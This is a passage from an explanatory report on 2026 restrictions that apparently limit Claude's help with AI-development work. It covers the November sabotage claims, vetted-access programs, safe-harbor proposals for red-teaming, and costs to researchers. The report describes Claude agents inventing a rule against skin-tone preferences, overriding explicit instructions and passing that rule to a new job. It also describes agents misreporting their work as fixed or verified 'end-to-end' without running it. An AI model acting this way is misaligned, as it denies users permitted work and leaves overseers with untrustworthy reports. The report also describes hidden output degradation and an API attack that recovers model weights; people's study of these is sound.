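The safeguards made little difference on some other tests. Fable 5 scored 80 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, and Mythos 5 scored 80.3 percent. Both scored 85 percent on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. The loss depends on how often the tasks trigger a classifier and on what happens afterwards, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction to Fable's results.

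If the switches had been hidden, an evaluator would have seen only the 84.3 percent score and might have concluded that Fable 5 was barely better than Opus 4.8. With visible flags, the evaluator can report the score customers get and show the flagged trials separately. Dropping those trials would be a mistake, because the remaining tasks may be easier or may suit one model better than another.

Hidden degradation can also spoil experiments that don't evaluate Claude. Suppose a team uses Claude to write code for two ways of ordering the same training data. The second requires several machines, so a classifier flags it, and the secretly weakened code loses 5 percent of the examples. The resulting model is worse, and the team concludes that the second ordering doesn't work. Repeating the run with ten different random starting points wouldn't help, because every run would use the same faulty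 code, and the repetition would make the false result look more certain.

Careful researchers test code whoever wrote it, and good tests might catch the missing examples. But researchers decide how much to test partly from their experience of how often and how a tool fails. That experience becomes a poor guide if the tool's maker deliberately introduces errors into one kind of work and hides them.

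### The sabotage claims of November 2026

The suspicion returned in late November, when developers began posting that Claude was sabotaging their machine learning work. Freedom Bunker, which republished an article from the combative financial blog ZeroHedge, collects many of the original posts and their dates. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that the complaints concerned many kinds of work, including AI research.

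On November 27, Astropulse, an artist who makes image models for pixel art, posted pictures from two models he had built, one with Claude and the other with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The model built with Claude still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Gemini produced clean images after 4,000. He said that Claude had built something other than what it described, ignored explicit instructions, slowed the training and used too few high-resolution examples, although all the tests had passed.

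Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that this was not a side-by-side test, because the Neon session "was started on top of Claude". If so, Neon began with the code and perhaps the lessons of the failed attempt, and a second attempt often goes better whichever model makes it. Astropulse said on November 28 that he was collecting material for Anthropic to examine. His pictures are good evidence that the first model was bad, but they don't show why.

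Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, published more evidence than anyone else. His engineer assembled a timeline from Claude's work logs and the company's chat messages and code history, and Neon summarised it. According to this account, an engineer told Claude on October 15 to test every preference members had stated about looks, including skin tone. On October 20, the company's machine learning lead said to keep each preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within about 90 minutes, two helper agents that Claude was running had excluded ethnicity and skin tone as protected traits.

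Two days later, Claude told the engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. A review agent recommended that a human decide, but the agent repairing the code deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". According to Keeper, about 6.5 percent of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. A member who asked for light skin and blue eyes also lost the preference for blue eyes.

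Kozloski called this silent sabotage. A commentator known as Crémieux, whom he had invited to check the logs, disputed the word "silent". Claude had told the engineer on October 22 that "the fix drops those preferences", and the summary submitted with the code for review mentioned this in one line. No person had read all of the code. Kozloski replied that nobody had asked for the rule, and that a paid model shouldn't need such close supervision.

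If the logs are accurate, Keeper has shown a serious failure: Claude overrode instructions and then gave misleading reports. But the case is poor evidence for a hidden policy against AI development. A rule about dating preferences has nothing to do with pretraining pipelines or chip design, and this one also removed preferences about features the model didn't track, such as freckles. The sequence fits the excessive caution that Arbus blamed for some of the trouble. On November 20, another agent picked up the skin-tone rule and applied it to a new job. Kozloski also accused Claude of deliberately damaging a model that estimates IQ, but he was still gathering the logs for that claim.

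Other complaints were similar. Youssof Al Toukhi, a mobile game developer, said Claude had treated a four-day-old consultation paper as law and broken advertising tracking for 60 percent of his test players. He counted 58 such policies in his game and, in his own audit, attributed about 40 of them to AI agents. Mobile games are far from frontier AI research, but this looks like the same excess of caution.

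A developer called Wappy was working closer to the restricted field, building software to run language models. He had Neon audit 40 days of Claude's work, and Neon classed 142 of 413 code changes by Opus as "security theater". But he had asked it to find "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and Kozloski had likewise told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged his code. A model given such an instruction will tend to find examples, and any large body of code contains some bad decisions. Neither audit included code from other models or from people, so neither shows whether Claude's work was unusual.

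Claude's confessions are even weaker evidence, because an apology mainly shows that the user complained. Breunig points out that chatbots almost always apologise, even for choices that were right, as Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports. When one user asked about Keeper, Claude replied, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop", but added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. Realtid's *Användare hävdar att Claude försöker sabotera* reports that Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder who has done contract work for Anthropic, said Claude admitted its mistakes when he challenged it but did not explain them.

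### What Anthropic denied, and when each limit applied

"Claude has not been trained to sabotage work," Arbus wrote on November 28. In his reply to Schirano, he also said that Anthropic does not lower the quality of answers about AI research while the model is running, according to Soha. He added that the company had done this for the first two days after Fable 5's launch, and called it a mistake. The two denials differ because sabotage through training would be built into the weights, whereas the June limits altered the model's work on particular requests.

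Anthropic's record gives users good reason to be suspicious, but it also counts slightly in the company's favour. In June the company secretly degraded answers, but it disclosed the practice in the system card the day it began. Hidden sabotage in November would have required the company to also lie about it.

Much of the confusion came from old documents. On November 28 a user named Kevin Bass posted the original card as proof that Anthropic admits to sabotaging users' AI work. The card did describe hidden limits, but Anthropic had withdrawn them more than five months earlier. Freedom Bunker reports that a revised version with a list of changes was available, but the June 9 version was still on Anthropic's website with no note of later changes, so a reader could easily take it for current policy. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Anthropic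 had since modified the hidden limit.

| Dates in 2026 | Limits on AI development work | What users could know |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to about June 11 | Hidden degradation in Fable 5 | That the practice existed, but not which answers it affected |
| From the week of June 11 | Visible fallback or refusal | Each flagged request |
| From November 9, in Fable 5.2 | Some research skills weakened in training, plus visible fallback on a few topics | The general limit and each fallback, but not how training changed a particular answer |

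As with hidden degradation, users aren't told when the limit Anthropic trained into Fable 5.2 has made an answer worse. But Anthropic announced the limit, and no classifier secretly decides which requests get a weaker model, so a benchmark score for Fable 5.2 describes the model that everyone gets. The limit may explain some disappointing research results with Fable 5.2, but it can't explain those with Opus 5.5, which did not have this training. For example, Keeper's log lists Opus 5.5 as a co-author of the change that dropped members' preferences.

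A model that gives up early can also look like one that is holding back. According to the Mythos 5.2 system card, as reported in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026), the model quit without running an experiment in 63 percent of research tests. Fable 5.2 has the same weights, so its users might well see the same behaviour and suspect a hidden rule. The figure doesn't show whether the deliberate training limit or an ordinary flaw caused the behaviour.

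### A test that could settle the question

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of the sabotage claims. Breunig's experiments come closest. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of a movement that favours faster technological progress, asked Anthropic to publish third-party benchmarks or audits because he found it hard to trust the company after June.

A fair comparison would give Claude and a rival model identical copies of a project and the same instructions, start each run in a new session, and have judges score the results without knowing which model produced them. It would also need tasks outside machine learning. Suppose Claude fails 30 percent of model-training tasks and 20 percent of equally long web programming tasks, while the rival fails 28 percent and 19 percent. Claude's extra failures on machine learning come to:

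(30 − 20) − (28 − 19) = 1 percentage point

In that case machine learning is simply harder for both models. If Claude failed 45 percent of the training tasks, the excess would be 16 points and would need an explanation. But with 100 runs in each of the four groups, the standard error would be nearly 9 points, so even that result might be due to chance. Halving the error would take about 400 runs in each group. The claims so far are based on single projects.

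Opus 5.5 would be a better model to test than Fable 5.2, because Fable 5.2's announced limit should cause extra failures on some research tasks. The testers would also have to record every visible fallback and analyse those runs separately. If Opus 5.5 still did much worse on machine learning than expected from the rival's results, the test would show a real weakness, but not whether Anthropic had intended it.

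Only someone with access to Anthropic's systems could check intent directly, by examining the training data and seeing whether the servers alter prompts, activations or weights for requests about AI research. Anthropic's staff could use the session identifiers that Arbus requested to trace what went wrong in a particular case, but everyone else would still have to take the company's word for it.

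## Access programs for vetted users

A developer that can't judge a request from its text can check the sender beforehand. In a trusted access program, the developer vets people or organisations and gives those it approves a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded such programs in 2026. Demand was strong because many people who defend computer networks had been facing high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

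### One model, different safeguards

Anthropic's vetted partners use Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. Anthropic can therefore lift a restriction for one customer by turning off the relevant classifier for that customer's traffic. At launch both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so nobody could get past the safeguards by paying more.

The name Mythos 5 covers more than one configuration. In June, Anthropic gave its cybersecurity partners the model without the cyber safeguards. It planned to give selected biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but with the cyber safeguards still on. A vaccine researcher approved for virology would get no extra help with hacking.

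The two versions do most work about equally well. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent on a set of scientific research tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent. The difference is much larger in the restricted fields. In Anthropic's launch tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, though nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers.

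OpenAI eases the safeguards on its ordinary models for approved users, and it also trains separate models for them. In April 2026 it offered its most thoroughly vetted customers GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had fine-tuned for additional security capabilities. Cyber models have different weights from ordinary GPT models, so when a user switches to one, a change in the results may come from the training as well as from the missing safeguards.

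### Anthropic's programs

Through Project Glasswing, announced on April 7, 2026, Anthropic gives organisations access to its strongest security model so they can find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic chooses partners by how much damage an attack on them could do. It estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 more in June, from more than 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. Each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so even a small program can do a lot of good. But Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will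 need such tools. If 200,000 need them, the program's roughly 200 partners made up only 0.1% of that total.

After the Commerce Department's order took both models offline, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on June 26 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). Fable 5 came back on July 1. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but it probably returned first because officials could see from the vetted list exactly who would be using it.

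Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which originally eased the safeguards only on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a new version of the program on October 6, with three tiers that all include Mythos 5.1. Teams can now apply for Mythos 5.1 instead of waiting for Anthropic to choose them. Glasswing members are moving to the tier called Specialized Access. Anthropic does not seem to have published how many teams have joined.

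The biology program has moved more slowly. In August Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government, and by November life scientists could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic planned to start with a small number of researchers and doesn't seem to have given a figure since.

Vetted users accept monitoring in return for access. The 30-day storage rule also covers Mythos models. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are ready, eligible customers of the cyber program who already had zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's page lists no such exception for biologists.

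### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it as part of Daybreak, its range of security products. The program has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work such as analysing malicious software and reviewing code, and is open to individuals, companies and governments. Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as authorised attacks on a client's systems, and individuals can't apply for it.

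An individual must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device that stores a login credential that can't be copied. This makes it hard for a thief to take over an approved account remotely, but the owner can still give the key to someone else.

Organisations apply by describing their security work and what they want the model for. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. A purchase or contract does not guarantee approval.

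The limits that OpenAI lifts depend on the model as well as the tier. This was the position at the end of November 2026:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
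| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue approval therefore gets the same refusals from OpenAI's newest models as any other customer. In the newer versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, even approved users have to turn Daybreak on before making a request. This is sensible because it keeps a security engineer's unrelated work under the normal safeguards.

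Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access, share it with outsiders or build it into a product for their own customers. OpenAI still monitors requests automatically and can block, slow or reroute any that look dangerous. For GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation must also register the internet addresses its requests will come from. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. Its Daybreak help pages do not give the number of members.

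OpenAI has a separate program for biologists, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls, and asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for the organisation. Their research purpose must also fit the institution's mission, so a property firm seeking help with virus research would not qualify.

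### The accounts that lost access in August 2026

On August 19, 2026, individual members of Daybreak Blue began reporting on OpenAI's community forum that they had lost access. One person in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* had passed verification eight days earlier, and another had used the program for more than a month. Several said they had received no warning. The account page showed them the option to start verification, as if they had never done it.

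OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", and that it had emailed them instructions for verifying again. On its help page, it said that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, and that the error was its own. This suggests that the company was withdrawing approvals it no longer trusted, not accusing anyone of misuse. It didn't explain the fault or say how many people had lost access.

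Verifying again did not work for everyone. One member reported failing three times and then losing the option to try again. Another said support staff had confirmed the original fault but couldn't restore the old approval or change the new result. Outsiders can't check these accounts, but they are consistent with the help page, which stated on August 20 that verification "does not support retries or appeals". Staff couldn't override a decision or explain it.

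These rejections don't show that the applicants were unsuitable. In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company said that Anthropic's program had verified them instantly, while OpenAI's kept rejecting them even though they had passed the identity check run by OpenAI's contractor, Persona. The companies may have applied different criteria, or OpenAI's system may have been faulty, but the researcher had no way to find out which.

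By late November OpenAI had relaxed the rule slightly. The verification page may now offer a second attempt, but staff still can't override a refusal or give details of the checks behind it.

### Machine learning research has no such program

Neither company appears to offer an equivalent for machine learning. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access*, the sign-up form for its verification programs, lists only cybersecurity and life sciences, and OpenAI's published programs cover the same two fields. Developers do make private arrangements, such as the one that let METR test a stronger early version of Fable 5.2, but a doctoral student whose data loader triggers the frontier LLM classifier has no public program to apply to.

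Anthropic already verifies academics when it gives them credits. Under an offer it announced in August, the head of a lab at a university or nonprofit institution can verify their position and then add the lab's other researchers to the plan. Researchers can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Anthropic could use much the same check to decide who is exempt from its limits on AI development.

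This is close to the exemption for academics and nonprofit researchers that Lambert proposed in June. He argues that ideas become accepted when many independent researchers have tested them, so science can't advance inside a few companies, however good their models are. He had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually, and said the secrecy had reduced his trust in the company more than a restriction would have.

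Since November the proposal has had a technical problem that didn't exist in June. An exemption could turn off the classifiers, but it couldn't restore the research skills that Anthropic weakened when it trained Fable 5.2. Mythos 5.2 has the same weights, so moving researchers to it wouldn't help. Anthropic would have to run another version of the model for them or offer Fable 5.1 without its classifiers. Fable 5.1 is much weaker at some other tasks. It scores 32.4 percent on one of Anthropic's coding benchmarks, compared with 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2.

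### Impersonation, resale and favoritism

A competitor could try to enter a research program by posing as a university laboratory. Existing checks would stop a crude attempt, because a passport and a live photograph show who the applicant is, and the institution can confirm that the person works there. A serious competitor would more likely find a real professor willing to cooperate, which no identity check would detect. The program could require the university to apply for a named project and take responsibility for it. This would discourage cheating, since the university would risk losing access for all its laboratories.

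A spending limit would give only partial protection. At Fable 5's launch price, $50,000 buys a billion tokens of output. Generating them takes a tiny amount of computing compared with a frontier training run, but a company would need far less text than that to get advice on its training pipeline.

Resale is easier to control. Exempt accounts would be valuable, so some members would be tempted to share them, as people already do with ordinary accounts. Anthropic could copy OpenAI's ban on passing access to outsiders and its requirement that requests for the most sensitive model come from registered addresses. A six-person laboratory that suddenly sent requests all day and night would also stand out, although an automated experiment can look the same.

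But a competitor may not need access to the account, because academic machine learning researchers normally publish their methods, and often their code. If an exempt laboratory used Claude to invent a faster way to train language models, every competitor could read about it. A Glasswing partner, by contrast, can repair a flaw it finds in its software without telling attackers how to exploit it. Anthropic could forbid exempt laboratories to publish, but then the program would no longer support the open science that Lambert wants to protect.

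Anthropic has a consistent reason to refuse access for research on better training methods for very large models, because those methods would directly help its competitors. A way of detecting deception in a small model would help competitors much less, and the public would benefit if competitors adopted it. An exemption for named projects could therefore address most of Anthropic's concern, while the general exemption that Lambert proposed could not.

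Favoritism is already a complaint in cybersecurity. Security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also depend on which models they can get, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quoted Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, as saying that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in the field. OpenAI then began by admitting a limited group of vetted companies and researchers, which may have been prudent but favored those it admitted first.

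The risk is greater in machine learning because the applicants may study, criticise or compete with the company that judges them. Lambert, for example, had just called Anthropic anti-science. If Anthropic turned him down, few people would believe that it had considered only the risk of giving him access. If it admitted him, he might hesitate to criticise it again. Anthropic can estimate how many people would suffer if attackers shut down a water company, but it has no similarly obvious way to rank research proposals by need.

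Publishing the criteria and giving written reasons for each refusal would reduce this problem. An outside panel could hear appeals, much as research funders use independent reviewers. These changes would take staff and money, and the developer would have to give up some control, but they require no new technology. OpenAI's handling of the August removals shows that the current programs are far from that standard.

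### Interfaces designed for research

Researchers were asking for better access well before these restrictions. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied the minimum access outsiders need to do useful safety research on a hosted model. Under structured access, a term they take from earlier work by Toby Shevlane, the developer controls how people interact with the model to prevent misuse and copying.

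One study drew on published papers and interviews with AI researchers. Access strongly influenced which projects researchers chose, and some had dropped plans to study behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Others could run their experiments but couldn't explain the results, because the developer hadn't disclosed enough about how it had built or trained the model.

The kind of access researchers needed depended on their field. Evaluators could do much of their work by sending prompts and reading answers, though they preferred to fine-tune the model first. Interpretability researchers often had to see and change the numbers inside the model. The interviewees agreed that mature interpretability methods would be very valuable for judging whether a model is safe, but disagreed about how attainable such methods were.

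Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" for trusted researchers. It would let them fine-tune models, get more information about each model and use families of related models, such as small and large versions with the same training. Old versions would remain available so that others could repeat experiments. The API would also show logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. An evaluator who asks a model whether a plan is safe could use logits to see whether it was 51 percent or 99 percent likely to answer "yes".

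Some of these features also help people copy a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this kind of information from OpenAI's API to recover one complete layer of two older models, for less than $20 each. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The result supports Bucknall and Trager's earlier proposal to give logits to vetted researchers but not to everyone.

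Developers have adopted parts of the idea. Customers can fine-tune some hosted models, and since June Anthropic has told users which model answered a flagged request. Long-term availability is still poor. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, and has told its users to move to a newer model. After that, anyone who wants to repeat an experiment on it will need OpenAI to make an exception.

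A research API alone would not solve the problem Lambert raised. Bucknall and Trager were concerned with people who study a model, but many machine learning researchers only want to use one as a tool. Claude could still refuse to help an interpretability researcher write training code for a different model, even if the researcher had full access to Claude's activations.

### A safe harbor for good-faith testing

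Another proposal would protect researchers without giving them special access. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that developers' terms of service discourage people from testing models for dangerous flaws. To find out whether a model will give instructions for a crime, a tester has to ask for them, and the developer may then close the tester's account. The image company Midjourney, for example, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its model would reproduce copyrighted film scenes.

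Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. An attacker could claim to be a researcher, so they suggested that companies let universities or other independent bodies vet people, or at least provide a transparent appeals process. They considered the companies' own access programs an inadequate substitute, partly because those programs are not independent of the companies' commercial interests.

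A safe harbor would help anyone measuring how Anthropic's classifiers treat AI research. The best way to find the boundary is to send many slightly different requests and record which ones the classifiers flag. Anthropic stores prompts partly to detect attackers who do the same thing, so a student could lose their account for carefully studying false positives.

Developers now let some outsiders test their models, but mostly on the developers' own terms. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its classifiers, and it agreed to let OpenAI keep testing Claude after cutting off OpenAI's other access. These arrangements protect testers whom the company has invited or decided to allow. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have made a general promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers who test its models in good faith without asking first.

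## What researchers lose

When a classifier flags a request about AI development, no public program can grant the researcher an exemption. How much the researcher loses depends first on how much weaker the fallback model is.

### From the strongest model to the fallback

In June 2026, flagged requests were rerouted from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic published scores for both models in its system card. Among the coding tests, the gap was widest on FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks that the company Cognition made from real changes to open-source projects. The model receives a copy of the project and a description of one problem, then works alone until it has a fix. On the Diamond subset, where every model scored lower, Fable 5 scored 29.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent.

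| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Part of Fable's score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode Diamond | 29.3% | 13.4% | 54% |
| FrontierCode Main | 46.3% | 34.3% | 26% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.0% | 69.2% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 82.7% | 2% |

Anthropic ran Fable 5 with its safeguards on, so these scores can include work by Opus. On Terminal-Bench, Opus took over in about a fifth of the trials, which is one reason the gap there is so small.

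In the last column, the loss appears to grow with the difficulty of the work, but this depends on whether one counts successes or failures. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of failed tasks rises from 20 percent with Fable to 30.8 percent with Opus, an increase of about half. On FrontierCode Diamond, failures rise by only about a fifth, because both models fail most of the time. Successes matter more to a researcher who needs one very hard problem solved, while failures matter more to someone who hands over dozens of routine jobs and has to repair each bad one.

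Opus 4.8 was still a strong model in June. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on both parts of FrontierCode (13.4 percent to 5.7 percent on Diamond) and roughly matched it on Terminal-Bench. Judging by these tests, a researcher who switched from Claude to GPT-5.5 because of the fallback would not have got a more capable model.

Most of these tasks have little to do with machine learning. FrontierCode's examples include fixing a networking library and tightening the rules of a code checker. FrontierSWE does include some machine learning research, such as designing a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. Models have 20 hours for each of its 17 projects. Fable 5 had an average rank of 2.12, Opus 4.8 of 3.26 and GPT-5.5 of 3.94, where lower is better. Ranks show which model did better but not by how much, so they can't be turned into a percentage lost.

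The June scores no longer apply to the current switch, because both models have changed. Fable 5.2 now passes flagged AI development requests to Opus 5, although the newer Opus 5.5 is better. Anthropic advertises Opus 5.5 as a leader in agentic coding that costs 40 percent less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. But Opus 5.5 has its own classifier for frontier LLM development, so it would make little sense to send it requests that the same kind of classifier had just flagged.

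Anthropic weakened Fable 5.2's skills in kernels and language model architectures during training, so every user now gets help with this work at about the level of Opus 5.5. If a request is also flagged, the user gets Opus 5 instead. A user loses more when ordinary training code is flagged by mistake, because Fable 5.2 would otherwise have answered at full strength. Measuring today's loss would require scores for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 on the tasks that trigger the switch, and nobody seems to have published them.

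### How much agents contribute to machine learning research

Coding benchmarks give the model a well-defined problem and check its answer with a hidden test. A researcher also has to choose the problem and interpret the results, so a large drop in the model's coding ability could cause a smaller drop in research output.

Developers' claims about AI in research are impressive but hard to interpret. Anthropic says Claude models now write 90 percent of its code, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026). That figure measures only the amount of code written, and the remaining 10 percent could include most of the decisions. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had trained a model that was 100 times smaller than one recently published in *Science* and outperformed it. Anthropic planned to publish the results later.

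The system card is more useful because it describes ordinary sessions. Anthropic chose several of roughly median value from its staff's work. In one, an interpretability researcher wanted to steer a model in a new direction. Claude read the existing code, answered the researcher's questions, built the tools, ran the experiment and reported graded results. It also traced one failure to an outdated access key. The same work could easily take a graduate student several days.

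Anthropic also collected failures from 886 uses of a nearly final version of the model. In 41 of them, Claude stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case, it said it had verified a rebuilt reporting workflow "end-to-end" without running it, and the workflow failed as soon as the user tried it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones.

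The best independent evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model expects. The agents couldn't look up the findings because the papers weren't public. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' written work.

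Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 of API credit and rented graphics processors. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them, which the team fixed. This surprised the researchers' colleagues. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

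The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had started with sensible hypotheses and dropped them after small, weak tests. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Automated reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults in earlier drafts, but the agents added caveats instead of running better experiments.

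Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had their own answers to the question. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways, so the first setup probably did not cause the failures. The study is a few months old in a field that moves quickly, and it did not test Fable 5.

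The study happened to use Opus 4.8, the fallback for Fable 5 in June, so it helps show what researchers lost when the classifier moved them to that model. They still had a model that could do the engineering for a conference paper, and they could supply the judgment it lacked. The study can't show how much faster or more reliable Fable 5 would have been.

A simple calculation shows why losing some of an agent's ability may cost a project less than the benchmark scores suggest. If engineering takes a share e of a project's time, and an agent makes that part s times faster, the project takes

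T = (1 − e) + e/s

of the time it would take without an agent. Suppose engineering is 60 percent of a project that would take six months by hand. An agent that triples the speed of the engineering cuts the project to 3.6 months, and one that only doubles it cuts the project to 4.2 months. The weaker agent costs the researcher about 18 days. Having no agent at all would cost 2.4 months, so a fallback is much better than a refusal with nothing behind it. These figures are invented, and the real ones vary a great deal between projects.

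The restrictions may cover the topics where agents help researchers most. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts at tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small language model faster. Writing a fast kernel is another such task, because anyone can time the result. A researcher who works on training efficiency therefore loses help where agents are especially good, while one who studies model beliefs may lose very little.

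### How a small average can hide a large loss

Anthropic first estimated that its limits on AI development would affect 0.03 percent of traffic, but it expected the effect to be concentrated in very few organisations. As calculated earlier, the limits could have affected 30 percent of these organisations' requests if they used Claude an average amount, or 3 percent if they used it ten times as much.

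Even 3 percent is a lot for someone who uses Claude all day. If every request had an independent 3 percent chance of a flag, someone making 50 requests in a day would have a 78 percent chance of at least one flag. Real flags would probably cluster, because a project on distributed training produces many suspicious requests. One team might then lose the strong model for most of its work while another never saw a notice.

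Averages for a whole organisation can mislead in the same way. Suppose 3 percent of a university's requests are flagged, and all the flagged requests come from one laboratory that makes a tenth of the total. The laboratory's own rate is 30 percent, and an administrator who looked only at the university's figure would underestimate the problem.

The estimate also counts every request equally. In the original system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected the hidden limits to have "minimal behavioral impact" except on frontier model development. That may have been true of the model's behavior, but a single blocked request can hold up a day's work if the rest depends on the answer.

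### Interrupted projects

The best-documented interruption followed the government's June export order, which led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline until July 1. The model had by then been on the market for three days. Customers had no time to prepare, because the order reached the company at 5:21 on a Friday evening, according to *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quotes Haitham Mengad, co-founder of an AI music company, comparing Fable to a drug and saying he had realised this only when the model disappeared.

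Mengad's experience shows how quickly people come to depend on a model, but it isn't evidence about the classifier for AI development. Jiahao Shao's account of ended sessions in Hong Kong is still the most detailed evidence about that classifier, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. There seems to be no documented case of someone abandoning a thesis or missing a conference deadline because of a frontier LLM flag.

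Such cases are easy to foresee, however. Agents now work for days, as they did for Kirgis and colleagues. On the API, a flag stops the program unless the researcher has set up a retry, so if a flag comes at midnight, eight rented processors may stand idle until someone wakes up. At $2 an hour each, that would waste $128 by 8 a.m. At a university where groups book time on a shared cluster, the lost slot would matter more than the money, since the next one might be two weeks away.

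### Results that nobody can repeat

Anthropic sold at least four configurations of Fable 5 in its first two months. The limits on AI development went from hidden to visible in June, and new classifiers for cybersecurity and biology followed in July and August. Readers of a methods section that named only "Claude Fable 5" would not know which configuration the researcher had used. Someone who repeated the experiment in September could get a different result even if neither person made a mistake.

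Two laboratories might also get different results on the same day. If the account trust signals that Anthropic is bringing in for its Opus models favour an established university's account over a new account, the same prompt could be answered by the strong model at one laboratory and the weak model at the other. No one has shown this in a published comparison, but it is worth considering when a replication fails.

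Hosted models make replication harder even when nobody restricts them. DRACO, a benchmark for long research reports, originally used Google's Gemini-3-Pro to grade answers. That model is no longer available, so when Anthropic ran the benchmark, it used Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader and warned that its scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. The benchmark's creators had found that changing the grader could shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the systems' ranking stayed the same.

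Usage-based restrictions add to this problem because they can change the answer while the model's name stays the same. Researchers can limit the damage by recording the date, the model that answered each request and the reason for every refusal. If they also save the full outputs, others can check the analysis even if they can't rerun the experiment.

### Independent evaluation

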